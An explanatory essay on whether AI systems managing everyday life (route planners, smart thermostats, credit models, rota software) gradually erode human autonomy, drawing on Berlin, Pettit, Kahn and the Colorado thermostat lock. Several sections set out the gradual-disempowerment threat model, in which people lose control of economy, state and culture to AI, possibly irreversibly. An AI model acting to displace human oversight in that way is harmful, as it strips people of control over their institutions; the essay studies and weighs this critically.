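# Gradual loss of human autonomy to AI systems that manage everyday life: the argument and its critics

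## Autonomy, freedom and AI as a manager of everyday life

AI systems now make or shape many everyday decisions, such as which road to take, how warm to keep a room, who gets credit and who works on Saturday. People and firms adopt these systems because they are cheaper, faster or more accurate than whoever decided before. Writers in AI safety, law and political philosophy ask whether adopting them across enough of life could reduce human autonomy without anyone intending it, and whether that would matter if every step brought a benefit. The debate takes some of its terms from political philosophy, where "freedom" has several meanings, and some from engineering, where "autonomy" usually describes the machine.

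### One day, four systems

A shop worker in the European Union might drive to work, have a learning thermostat at home and have applied for a loan to replace her car.

When a driver asks Google Maps for directions, Google says the app considers live traffic, the simplicity of the route, road conditions and, if she has turned that preference on, fuel use. With the preference on, the app recommends the most fuel-efficient route when it takes roughly as long as the fastest one. Google picked these factors, but the driver can turn the fuel preference off, choose another route or ignore the directions. Tom's Guide, in *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now*, objects that fuel-saving routes have become the default and that this backfires for commuters and delivery drivers. Given Google's condition about arrival times, "slowest" looks like an exaggeration. Still, a driver who never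 opens the settings accepts Google's decision about how to weigh time against fuel.

A smart thermostat can turn the heating down while a resident is out. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes how the device builds a schedule from the resident's adjustments and adds energy-saving temperatures using her phone's location or a motion sensor. The stated aims are comfort and savings. The resident can choose among three settings: "Automatic" changes the schedule and notifies her, "Suggestions" proposes changes for her to accept or reject, and "Off" leaves the schedule alone. She therefore keeps a good deal of control. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains that on older models, the automatic schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once.

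At lunch the lender sends the applicant its decision, made after a computer assessed her creditworthiness. Article 18 of the European Union's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires the assessment to establish that she is likely to meet her obligations under the agreement. It does not specify how a lender's model should balance the cost of turning away a sound borrower against the cost of a bad loan. The applicant cannot adjust the model or switch it off, but where automated processing is involved, she can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Her position still depends on where she lives, since Spain had not approved its reform by that date, as Qué! reported in *Ley de crédito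 al consumo* (2026).

"Algorithmic management" is software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks, such as allocating work schedules. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about fifteen uses of it. Ninety per cent of the American managers said that their firms had at least one such tool, against an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures need care because the OECD's definition is broad and includes tools that contain no AI. Euronews (2025) reported a much lower figure from a study for the European Commission, which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

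The employer decides the rota, directly or by choosing the software and its settings. The aim would typically be to cover expected demand with as few paid hours as possible. What the worker can change depends on the employer, her contract and whether anyone in the shop can explain the result. Among managers who use these tools, 28 per cent told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic.

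### What the measure leaves out

All four are efficiency-optimised systems, meaning that somebody built or selected them because they score well on measured goals such as cost, speed, safety or throughput. A shop manager who tries two scheduling programs and keeps the one that produces the lower wage bill has optimised for wages by selection, without writing any code.

An optimiser compares options by their score, so it ignores anything the score leaves out. Suppose a scheduling program minimises wage cost. Rota A costs €1,000 and puts two parents who share childcare on different evenings. Rota B costs €995 and puts them both on the same evenings. The program picks B, and would do so even for a saving of one cent, because its score doesn't include childcare. If the designer adds a €20 penalty for each such clash, B scores €1,015 and the same program picks A. A more powerful optimiser using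 the original score would only be better at finding cheaper rotas, some of which would be worse for the parents.

Things the measure omits won't necessarily disappear. A fast road may happen to be pleasant, and a designer can rule out some options regardless of how they would score. Without such a rule, though, what the measure omits survives only by coincidence, and it is most at risk where keeping it would slightly lower the score.

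Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* that YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm in 2012 to optimise more for watch time and less for clicks, so that creators would make videos people finished. Watch time then grew by 50 per cent a year until 2015. But the company had not chosen to measure accuracy, and the change also gave an advantage to conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold attention well. Similarly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that the mathematical objectives used to train general-purpose AI often capture only part of what developers intend. For example, a developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text while hoping for a product that gives accurate and helpful information.

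### Three standards for the same loan

Whether any of this reduces freedom depends on what freedom is. Three ideas do most of the work in the debate.

Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who gave the idea its best-known modern statement, compared a choice to a set of doors. A person is free in that choice only if every door is open, including those they don't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) recalls Berlin's argument that if only the preferred door had to be open, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

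Freedom as non-domination means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Pettit, its leading contemporary defender, adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's image of open doors. The doorkeeper leaves every door open but can shut any of them at his discretion, so the person goes through only with his permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the traditional example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, the slave has a good measure of it, and gains more as he learns to keep the master in a good mood. Defenders of non-domination find that absurd. Their critics reply that non-domination is only a roundabout name for secure non-interference. Pettit answers that an exceptionally benevolent master also provides that security but is still a master.

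Power over another person need not be domination if it is controlled, on one account by effective rules that everyone concerned knows, and on another by the people subject to it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the keys tonight, but he does so on her instructions. Much delegation to machines resembles this arrangement, at least at first.

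Autonomy is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them, which requires competence and real options, not just freedom from interference. Rubel and his co-authors imagine a voter who uses a wheelchair and whose polling station has stairs but no ramp. No one forbids her to vote, but she cannot get in and has no other way to cast a ballot. Rubel and his co-authors also worry about where aims come from. One Uber driver told researchers about giving 94 rides in roughly three days while trying to reach "platinum" status, which brought better pay. No one forced the driver to keep going, but they argue that the reward scheme existed to put drivers in a state where their choices no longer reflected their own values.

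This idea of autonomy is open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity (having values that are one's own), agency (being able to enact one's choices) and the competence that supports both, but note that researchers have no agreed definition for human-AI interaction. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* treats autonomy as a capacity that people cultivate by practice, so a person could lose it through disuse. Berlin distrusted the broader group of "positive" ideas of liberty, which equate freedom with self-mastery, because others can use them to justify coercing a person in the name of what she "really" wants.

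The shop worker's loan shows how the three ideas differ. Suppose the lender approves it within seconds. Her negative liberty is intact, because she may decline the offer. Her autonomy has grown, because she wanted a car and can now buy one. Whether she is dominated depends on the lender's power to refuse her. If it could have done so for any reason or none, without having to explain itself, and she had nowhere else to borrow, then she can buy the car only because the lender chose to let her. On Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, and a company counts as one, so the lender would be dominating her, using the software as a tool. The rights to an explanation and a review in Article 18 limit that power, but it is uncertain by how much, because the lender itself carries out the review.

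Now suppose the lender refuses, follows known rules and reviews the case properly when she asks. A defender of non-domination may have no complaint. Her autonomy has probably shrunk because she has lost a real option, although a correct refusal may also have spared her a debt that would have closed off other options later. The refusal does not reduce her negative liberty, because a private lender that declines to lend has interfered with nobody. But Article 18 also requires member states to ensure that lenders grant credit only when the assessment indicates likely repayment. If she and the lender both wanted to take the risk anyway, the law would stop them, and by this standard the interference would come from the protective rule, not the software.

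### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system make or carry out a decision that a person used to make. Four degrees of delegation cover most everyday cases.

- The system informs. A map shows where traffic is heavy, and the driver works out what to do about it.
- The system recommends. The map highlights one route, or the thermostat proposes a new bedtime temperature and waits. The person still chooses, though from a list she did not draw up. The Cosmos Institute describes this change as one from originating a choice to selecting among candidates.
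- The system acts unless stopped. On its automatic setting the thermostat changes the schedule and sends a notice, and the resident has to step in if she disagrees.
- The system acts with no way to stop it. The person learns the outcome and can at most contest it afterwards.

Engineers have long used finer scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry can build on. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a scale for AI agents, software that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is an agent asked to help a user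 understand the economic impact of generative AI. An operator does the planning while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator can edit a plan that the agent drafts, and the two divide the work. A consultant gives preferences when asked, while the agent runs the project. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations, and an observer only monitors.

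Feng and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. This is close to delegation, and the user of a highly autonomous agent may have either high or low autonomy. Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. A very capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before each action. The thermostat is a household example, since the same device has three settings. If Feng and colleagues are right, better AI does not by itself force people to delegate more, though competition or convenience might.

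Scales of this kind can miss how little control people have over decisions about their own loans and shifts. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever first requests the agent's services, so when a bank runs a credit model, the user is the bank. A loan officer may be free to overrule the model's recommendation, but for the applicant, who can only hope for a review, the same model belongs at the far end of the scale. The same is true of a worker who receives a rota that only the shop manager could edit. The degree of delegation therefore has to be stated for a particular person, because the human who "stays in control" may not be the one whose life is affected.

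### Who disagrees, and about what

Some AI safety researchers hold that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small delegations to AI, without any AI seizing power. This thesis is known as gradual disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues consider it "highly speculative" that individual losses of autonomy could build up into effects across society, and say that methods for detecting such effects are lacking. Libertarians, who judge an arrangement by whether it interferes with people and whether they consented to it, reject much of the diagnosis. Others care most about the quality of decisions and would let AI decide wherever it decides better. The most extreme version of this view is a handover, a deliberate transfer of authority over society's decisions from humans to AI. Legal scholars and regulators look for remedies in rights, limits and divided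 power, while design theorists look for them in how the products are designed.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions, which the shop worker's day illustrates. The first is whether a loss that a person agrees to step by step is a loss of freedom at all, since she agreed to the map, the thermostat and the loan application one at a time. The second is whether reliance weakens the ability to decide. After ten years of following directions, she may or may not still be able to find her own way. The third is whether people can still opt out. She can switch off the thermostat's schedule this evening, but it is much less clear whether people can refuse such systems or go back once lenders, employers and neighbours have all arranged their affairs around them.

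## The argument that freedom can shrink without anyone choosing it

The shop worker, her employer and her lender each had a reason to adopt the systems that now shape her day. The argument that she could still end up less free has five premises.

1. AI systems do many everyday tasks better than the people or procedures they replace, judged by what the adopters measure.
2. Those measures leave out the value of being able to do things another way.
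3. Each person or firm that delegates a task gains by it, given what everyone else is doing.
4. As more of them delegate, the fallback becomes dearer or disappears. A fallback is a way of doing something without the AI system, such as a staffed counter, cash or manual control.
5. By then, the people who would object have lost either the skill to manage without the system or the bargaining power to insist on an alternative.
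6. People therefore have fewer real options than before, although nobody chose that result.

The argument is mainly about autonomy, a kind of freedom that requires real options. Negative liberty, or freedom from interference, may be unaffected because nobody has stopped anyone from doing anything. Libertarians object to the argument on this basis.

Few people dispute that AI does many tasks better by its adopters' own measures, but "better" may only mean cheaper. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) expects companies to replace employees with AI "even if humans would do the job better", because software works at all hours and doesn't need raises. If he is right, the argument applies to mediocre systems as well as excellent ones.

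The argument depends mainly on the claims that doing things without AI becomes harder or more expensive, and that people lose the skills and bargaining power they would need to object. If the first claim were false, anyone who regretted delegating could go back, as a thermostat's owner can return to setting it by hand. If the second were false, the loss of freedom might be temporary, because people would notice it, complain and get closed service counters reopened. If both claims hold, the result is lock-in, meaning that going back has become too difficult or expensive for most people. Whether reliance on AI erodes skill is an empirical question, and the strength of the argument depends on the evidence.

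None of the argument's premises involves a hostile AI. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, expects people to lose control gradually. AI agents do narrow tasks well, so people give them more tools and more freedom to act. Each of these decisions can be rational, yet people end up with formal authority over systems they no longer effectively control. An AI that always did exactly what its owner asked would fit the argument at least as well as a hostile one, since people delegate more to a system they trust.

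### The railway to Ithaca

The idea that many private gains can add up to a shared loss is much older than modern AI. Kahn developed it in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), after Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The railway was the only reliable way into town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Ticket sales no longer covered the cost, and the company closed the line in May 1959. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the closure dismayed the commuters whose choices had caused it.

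Kahn's explanation is that the travellers and the railway were making decisions of different sizes. A traveller decided how to make one trip, which could not determine whether the line survived, so there was little reason to consider its survival. The railway had to decide whether to run trains at all. Its only evidence from customers was the sum of those trips, and nobody ever asked the travellers whether the line should keep running. In Kahn's view, consumers can suffer because they can express their preferences in the market only through such narrow choices.

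Kahn also proposed a test, in which each resident asks how much she would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains available. If the answer was more than she spent on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure. Kahn tried this on himself and found that he would have pledged more than he had spent.

### A hundred households

In an invented example, a staffed service costs 300 a year to run, however many people use it, and 100 households cover this with a fee of 3 each. A new AI service would save each household 10 a year, including the fee it would no longer pay. Having the staffed service as a backup is also worth 5 a year to each household, perhaps for when the AI service is down or can't deal with an unusual request.

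A household that switches gains 10. The other 99 each pay about 0.03 more, so the staffed service stays open and the household that left can still fall back on it. Every household can reason this way, so they all switch, the fees stop and the service closes. Each household has gained 10 and lost a fallback worth 5, so it is 5 better off. If each had paid 3 a year to keep the staffed service in reserve, it would have been 7 better off.

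No single household has much reason to pay the 3. If the others pay, the service will probably survive anyway, and if they don't, 3 will not save it. The market's answer is a subscription or pledge scheme, which might collect the money.

How bad the closure is depends on what the fallback is worth. The table shows each household's position compared with the start.

| Value of the fallback to each household | All switch and the service closes | All switch and each pays 3 to keep it |
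|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 better off | 7 better off |
| 5 | 5 better off | 7 better off |
| 12 | 2 worse off | 7 better off |

When the fallback is worth only 2, the households are right to let it go, because they would give up more by keeping it than it is worth to them. The loss of a fallback is therefore not in itself evidence that anything has gone wrong. When the fallback is worth 12, they end up worse off than if the AI service had never arrived. Switching offers a household a gain of 10 in every row, so someone who saw only that everyone had switched could not tell which row applied.

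The households in the table are all alike, but real ones would differ. Suppose that ten of the hundred dislike the AI service so much that switching would leave each of them 20 a year worse off, even after counting the fee they'd save. At first they stay where they are. Once the other ninety have left, the ten must cover the whole 300 between them, and the fee rises from 3 to 30. Staying would now leave each of them 27 worse off than before, and switching only 20, so they switch too. Each has made the best choice available and is 20 worse off because of what other people chose. So even before a fallback closes, it can become too expensive for the people who most want it.

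This can happen even if the households are neither foolish nor short-sighted. They know what the fallback is worth to them, but they face no decision in which they can act on that knowledge. This changes how to read the premise about measures. A system's score may omit the value of alternatives, but even users who care about alternatives may have no effective way to show it.

The example does not depend on AI either, since cars and buses did the same thing to a railway. People who lose one service can also still petition the council, take their business elsewhere or vote for someone who promises to reopen it. If AI is a special case, it is probably because it can replace people in so many activities at once, including those that give them leverage.

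### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human beings as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions cannot run without human work and thought, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true.

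The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can reliably buy coffee because growers, hauliers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI did most of the work, income would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

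States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave governments a reason to educate their citizens and extend political rights to them. This dependence also meant that an official or a soldier could refuse an order. To illustrate what happens when it weakens, they cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their people. The comparison supports their case but doesn't settle it, because Norway became a large oil producer and stayed a democracy, though it also continued to tax its citizens.

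The argument's account of culture is its most speculative part. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a practice that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems came to create, select and pass on much of culture among themselves.

Competition drives the change in all three areas. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives a possible sequence. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system that beats human traders, and its rivals copy it. The adopters feel successful, and nobody has reason to feel disempowered. Later a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. It becomes apparent only after this that the systems have been pursuing measures of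 success somewhat different from what is good for people.

Kulveit and colleagues think the links between the economy, culture and the state could spread damage as easily as they contain it. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but money can buy influence over both politics and attitudes, as the tobacco industry showed for decades. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without jobs, but they then rely on the state's payments while the state no longer relies on their taxes. The incentive to replace people also exists in all three areas at once, so there may be no unaffected institution left to correct the others.

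They conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible and might end in human extinction, without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". Preventing it would therefore take more than getting each AI system to do what its designers intend.

Each step in the argument is plausible, but the combined strength of the steps is unknown. Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from incentives and historical parallels, and they say that ways of measuring human influence still need to be developed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem may be very important but says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are. One reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might itself help people deal with the problem.

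### Influence and everyday freedom

Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about influence, meaning whether people can still steer the economy, culture and the state. The argument about everyday freedom is narrower and concerns the options one person has on an ordinary day.

People could lose collective control over their society without losing personal choice, and the reverse is also possible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people keep or even increase their wealth while their share in economic decisions shrinks. Someone in that world might have a wide choice of homes, hobbies and holidays but almost no say in society's direction. In the reverse case, a town can lose its last staffed counter while its voters keep full control of the council.

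The narrower argument also needs much weaker assumptions. A cheap booking system is enough to close a counter, even while human labour is still needed elsewhere. Everyday options could therefore shrink, as in the example of the hundred households, even if the thesis of gradual disempowerment is wrong or centuries early. For the same reason, evidence that options are shrinking would do little to show that humanity is on course to lose control of its institutions.

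Bargaining power connects the two claims. A worker who hates her automated rota can threaten to resign, which matters if her employer would struggle to replace her, but the threat would have very little effect if AI could do her job. It is hard to show from rotas and route planners alone that people lose their bargaining power, but gradual disempowerment, if it happened, would cause that loss on a large scale.

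They also overlap where refusing AI cuts a person off from other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI mediates much of conversation and entertainment, anyone who abstains will have less company. Some parts of culture might become inaccessible without AI, much as people now need a lawyer to deal with the legal system. Unlike in the household example, where staying out costs money, the person here loses friendships and shared references, which subsidizing a staffed counter would not restore.

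### Creep

In the table, how much each household values the fallback never changes. Frischmann and Selinger (2018), in *Re-Engineering Humanity*, give reasons to expect that it will. They use "techno-social engineering" for processes in which technologies and social forces combine to affect how people think, perceive and act, and they call its gradual spread "creep". For instance, the American driving licence began as proof that someone could legally drive, and people came to use it to buy alcohol and board aeroplanes.

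Their most detailed case comes from the school of one author's son. The district had won a $1.5 million grant for physical education and asked randomly selected pupils to wear activity watches for nine days, even in bed and in the shower. Parents could in principle refuse, but nearly all the children took part. The school treated participation as the default, and a parent who objected had to disappoint a child proud of being selected and then take the matter up with the school. The father wrote to the superintendent about a "child surveillance program". The phrase made people stop and think, but the discussion settled on better disclosure and consent, and very little changed.

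Frischmann and Selinger accept that the watches might help against obesity. But they are troubled that nobody had weighed the risk that children who wear a monitor day and night will find the next one easier to accept. They imagine the same school board proposing, a few years later, to add sensors that track pupils' attention through brain activity. Parents who would have rejected that at the outset might by then see it as an upgrade. They think satellite navigation had a similar effect, getting drivers used to sharing their location in return for directions and so making it easier to sell apps that show friends where you are.

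This is a slippery-slope argument. The economist Richard Thaler dismisses such arguments as "slope-mongering" and would judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a good slippery-slope argument identifies a plausible mechanism that leads from one step to the next and explains why it deserves attention. That seems a fair standard, and the rising fee in the household example meets it. Habituation to monitoring is plausible but less well established. Frischmann and Selinger discuss an American university that required students to wear fitness trackers, and they say the effect on the students' later attitudes still needs testing.

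If habituation happens, it makes the household example harder to interpret. Suppose that after ten years with the AI service, the households value the fallback at 2 instead of 5. According to the table, closing the fallback would now be the right decision, and the households would agree. But we couldn't tell from the lower value whether they had learned that they never needed the fallback or whether they resembled Berlin's prisoner, who becomes free by learning to like prison.

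Frischmann and Selinger compare this loss of freedom to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding a sheep to a shared pasture and together the herders ruin it. One of the routes they describe towards a fully managed life is "the aggregation of trillions of perfectly rational choices". But they also say it is often unclear whether people are doing this to themselves or companies are doing it to them, since a company may well want its customers to feel that they can't live without its product. This doesn't refute the argument, which is only that options can shrink without anyone intending it, but in particular cases somebody may have intended much of the loss.

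### Dependence that feeds on itself

The loss of skill and leverage could also speed up adoption. Frischmann and Selinger list six things that tend to accompany handing a task to someone or something else: passivity, less agency, less responsibility, more ignorance of how the task works, detachment and less independence. Less independence can lead people to forget how to do the task or lose the motivation to learn more. Delegating the next task then looks even more sensible, because the person would do it badly.

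*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mostly about national security, but a short passage describes a similar loop in companies and whole economies. It argues that human control could erode through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without any AI seizing it. In this account, companies that won't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. AI systems begin with emails and paperwork, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually essential infrastructure depends on the systems, people have lost the skills to take over, and shutting them down would cut off people's livelihoods.

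In the household example, 3 a year from each household could have kept the staffed service open. But in an economy that runs at machine speed, a human fallback might formally exist and still be useless, because no number of clerks could handle the volume in time. Preserving it would take more than money. Somebody would also have to slow down the surrounding systems, and anyone who did so alone would lose business to competitors.

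The passage outlines a forecast but gives no data on how fast dependence grows or where it stops. It compares this dependence to our reliance on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people in rich countries depend on electricity almost completely, and few of them would call themselves less free for it. The grid leaves people to decide what to do with the power it delivers, so the comparison is more reassuring about AI systems that inform or recommend than about those that decide.

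### Tocqueville and Ellul

Similar worries go back a long way. In *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear* (1840), the French political thinker Tocqueville described a mild, "tutelary" power that provides for people's security and pleasures and manages their main concerns, so that they make less and less use of their own free choice. Under it, he wrote, the will is "not shattered, but softened, bent, and guided". He thought freedom mattered more in small things than in great ones, because people meet subjection in small things every day and gradually give up exercising their own will. His guardian was an elected government, so citizens at least knew who was looking after them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a process with no such guardian. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he used "technique" to mean all the methods people adopt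 for their efficiency, and argued that it had come to develop by its own logic. Once people compare methods by measured results, he argued, the choice between them is practically automatic, and whoever appears to make it is only recording which method scored higher. Ellul's account is closer to the modern argument than Tocqueville's, but it is more fatalistic than the household example, where a payment of 3 a year would have changed the outcome.

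## How an efficient system narrows what people can do

The hundred households lost an option because the service behind it closed, but people can also lose options while every service stays open. A system can make an action impossible, catch every breach of a rule that used to go mostly unenforced, or leave an action lawful but make it expensive. How much freedom this removes depends largely on whether the people affected can override the system, which is usually someone's decision.

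### Rules and locks

Shortly before Christmas 2018, a drone sighting near London's Gatwick airport shut it for two days. Some people called for stricter rules, and the government widened the no-fly zone for drones. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. The legal scholar Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, treats these responses as different in kind, because a wider zone is a rule about what pilots ought not to do, which they can still choose to break, while a technical block removes that choice.

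Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for controlling conduct by making actions impossible instead of forbidding them. Designers can do this through products, places or automated processes. Brownsword puts the technologies that regulators use on a spectrum. At the soft end, a surveillance camera makes the police more likely to catch someone who breaks a rule, but she can still break it. At the hard end, the technology removes her practical options, whatever options she has on paper.

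Law works by communicating with people. According to Lucy, in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, it relies on their ability to understand a standard, think about it and adjust what they do, and it penalizes disobedience. Technological management doesn't rely on that ability. A one-way barrier, for example, works just as well on someone who has never heard of the rule behind it. Lucy concludes that moving from law to technological management would reduce the amount of human agency in the world.

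Suppose a driver has a badly injured passenger and the speed limit is 50. If the limit is only a rule, she can drive at 70 and explain herself to a court afterwards. If the car cannot exceed 50, she cannot act on her judgement that this journey is an exception. The designer could build in exceptions, but only for emergencies they foresaw. Drivers who would have kept to 50 anyway also lose the choice to obey, though that seems a much smaller loss. Lucy points out that fences, safes and vehicle immobilisers are technological management too, and hardly anyone regrets the options they take from thieves.

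Legislators have sometimes refused to let technology block a choice, even when the case for doing so was strong. Brownsword recounts that in 1974 the US Congress rejected an "interlock" that would have immobilised a car if its occupants were not wearing seat belts. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, but Congress regarded the private car as a private space.

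### Colorado, 30 August 2022

For hours on a hot day in Colorado, more than 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy could not set their smart thermostats below 78°F (about 26°C), according to RealClearPolicy's *CO Utility Locks Customer Thermostats Amid Heat Wave* (2022). The thermostats displayed the words "energy emergency." Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, the heat and heavy use of air conditioners.

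All of them belonged to a voluntary programme called AC Rewards. Xcel gave each member $100 for joining and $25 a year, and in return it could adjust their thermostats when demand was high. Members could normally override an adjustment. An Xcel vice-president told Denver7 that this was the first time in the programme's six years that they could not. The lock affected less than 2 per cent of Xcel's customers in the state, who numbered about 1.3 million according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022).

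Xcel had a serious reason to act. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that electricity supply and demand must match at all times. Demand that exceeds supply can damage equipment and cause long blackouts, and utilities may have to cut power to one region after another to prevent a larger failure. A few hours in a warm house are usually mild by comparison, and the affected households had accepted money to put up with them. Letting people override their thermostats would also have weakened the measure when the grid most needed it, because people most want to do so in the hottest hours.

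Some customers may not have known what they had agreed to. Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's home, told Denver7 that he had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. Xcel's Colorado subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado, had already promised to communicate better about enrolment and the events themselves in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), published that April after an evaluation of AC Rewards. Google tells Nest thermostat owners who join the programme that Xcel may call a "critical" event at any time of day if the grid urgently needs it.

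It is therefore false to say that nobody chose the lock. Xcel designed the programme, kept the power to suspend the override and used it that afternoon. The account holders chose to enrol, and those who understood the terms were in much the same position as Pettit's Andrea, who told Bob when to withhold the keys to her drinks cupboard. The comparison does not fit account holders who did not know that Xcel could suspend the override, or the partners, children and guests who lived with the temperature but had never signed anything.

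The programme continued after the lock. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new members in the first nine months of that year, but it does not separate those who joined before the lock from those who joined after it, so it does not show whether the lock put people off. When high temperatures and demand strained the system again in August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher. This was the same temperature as in 2022, but this time customers could ignore the request.

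None of this required AI. The fact-checking site PolitiFact notes that utilities have adjusted thermostats remotely for at least two decades. At first they did it by radio pager.

### A speed limiter that drivers can overrule

Brownsword's examples of hard technological management include a European Union proposal to fit all new cars with devices that would make them comply with speed limits. The EU adopted a softer law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) requires "intelligent speed assistance", a system that works out the speed limit from road signs, signals or map data and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The driver must still be able to exceed the limit and to switch the system off, although it comes back on each time she starts the car. The requirement has applied to new types of vehicle since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024, the dates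 given by the Council of the EU (2021).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between two kinds of system. One only warns the driver, for example with a flashing light and a sound, or by making the accelerator pedal push back. The other reduces engine power within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. The driver must be able to override this reduction by pressing the pedal harder, without having to push it all the way to the floor. The system then does not intervene again until, for instance, she slows to the limit or enters a lower one. With either design, the driver with the injured passenger can still drive at 70.

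Drivers do use such freedoms. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports a survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which 59 per cent did not use their assistance systems continuously and nearly one in five often switched them off. The survey covered several kinds of system, including lane-keeping, so it does not show how often car drivers override speed assistance.

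One reason to keep the override is that the system makes mistakes. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, warned that drivers may switch the system off if it repeatedly misreads speed limits, according to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*. If a car misreads a motorway sign as 50, its driver can now ignore a beep or press harder on the pedal. A hard limiter would hold her at 50 among much faster traffic.

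Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* quotes a commentator who expects that "the car is going to decide what you can and can't do". A writer for the road-safety charity Brake asks how a speed limiter that drivers can always turn off could interfere with their choice. Under the present rules, Brake's writer has the better argument. Drivers who dislike the limiter have the small inconvenience of switching it off on every journey, but they can still speed.

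This outcome was also deliberate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments decided that cars must have the system and that drivers must be able to override it. The Commission set the technical limits, manufacturers choose the form of the alert, and the driver decides how to respond.

### When every breach counts

When the police enforce a speed limit only occasionally, drivers have some leeway that the law does not mention. Suppose a driver slightly exceeds the limit 200 times a year, the fine is €100, and the police catch one breach in 500. She pays €40 a year on average. If cars reported every breach automatically, the same driving would cost her €20,000 a year. To keep her average bill at €40, the legislature would have to cut the fine to 20 cents.

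She would slow down long before she owed €20,000, and fewer people might die on the roads as a result. But the rule has become far more severe without anyone rewriting it. The legislators who set the fine at €100 knew that the police would catch few offenders, and the officials who later brought in automatic reporting may have wanted only to save on patrols. So "nobody chose it" could be true at first, but leaving the fine at €100 once the bills arrive is a decision.

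Complete enforcement belongs at the soft end of Brownsword's spectrum because the driver can still speed. In practice, its effect depends on her income. A €100 fine for every breach would stop most people from speeding about as effectively as a speed limiter, but a rich driver could treat it as a toll.

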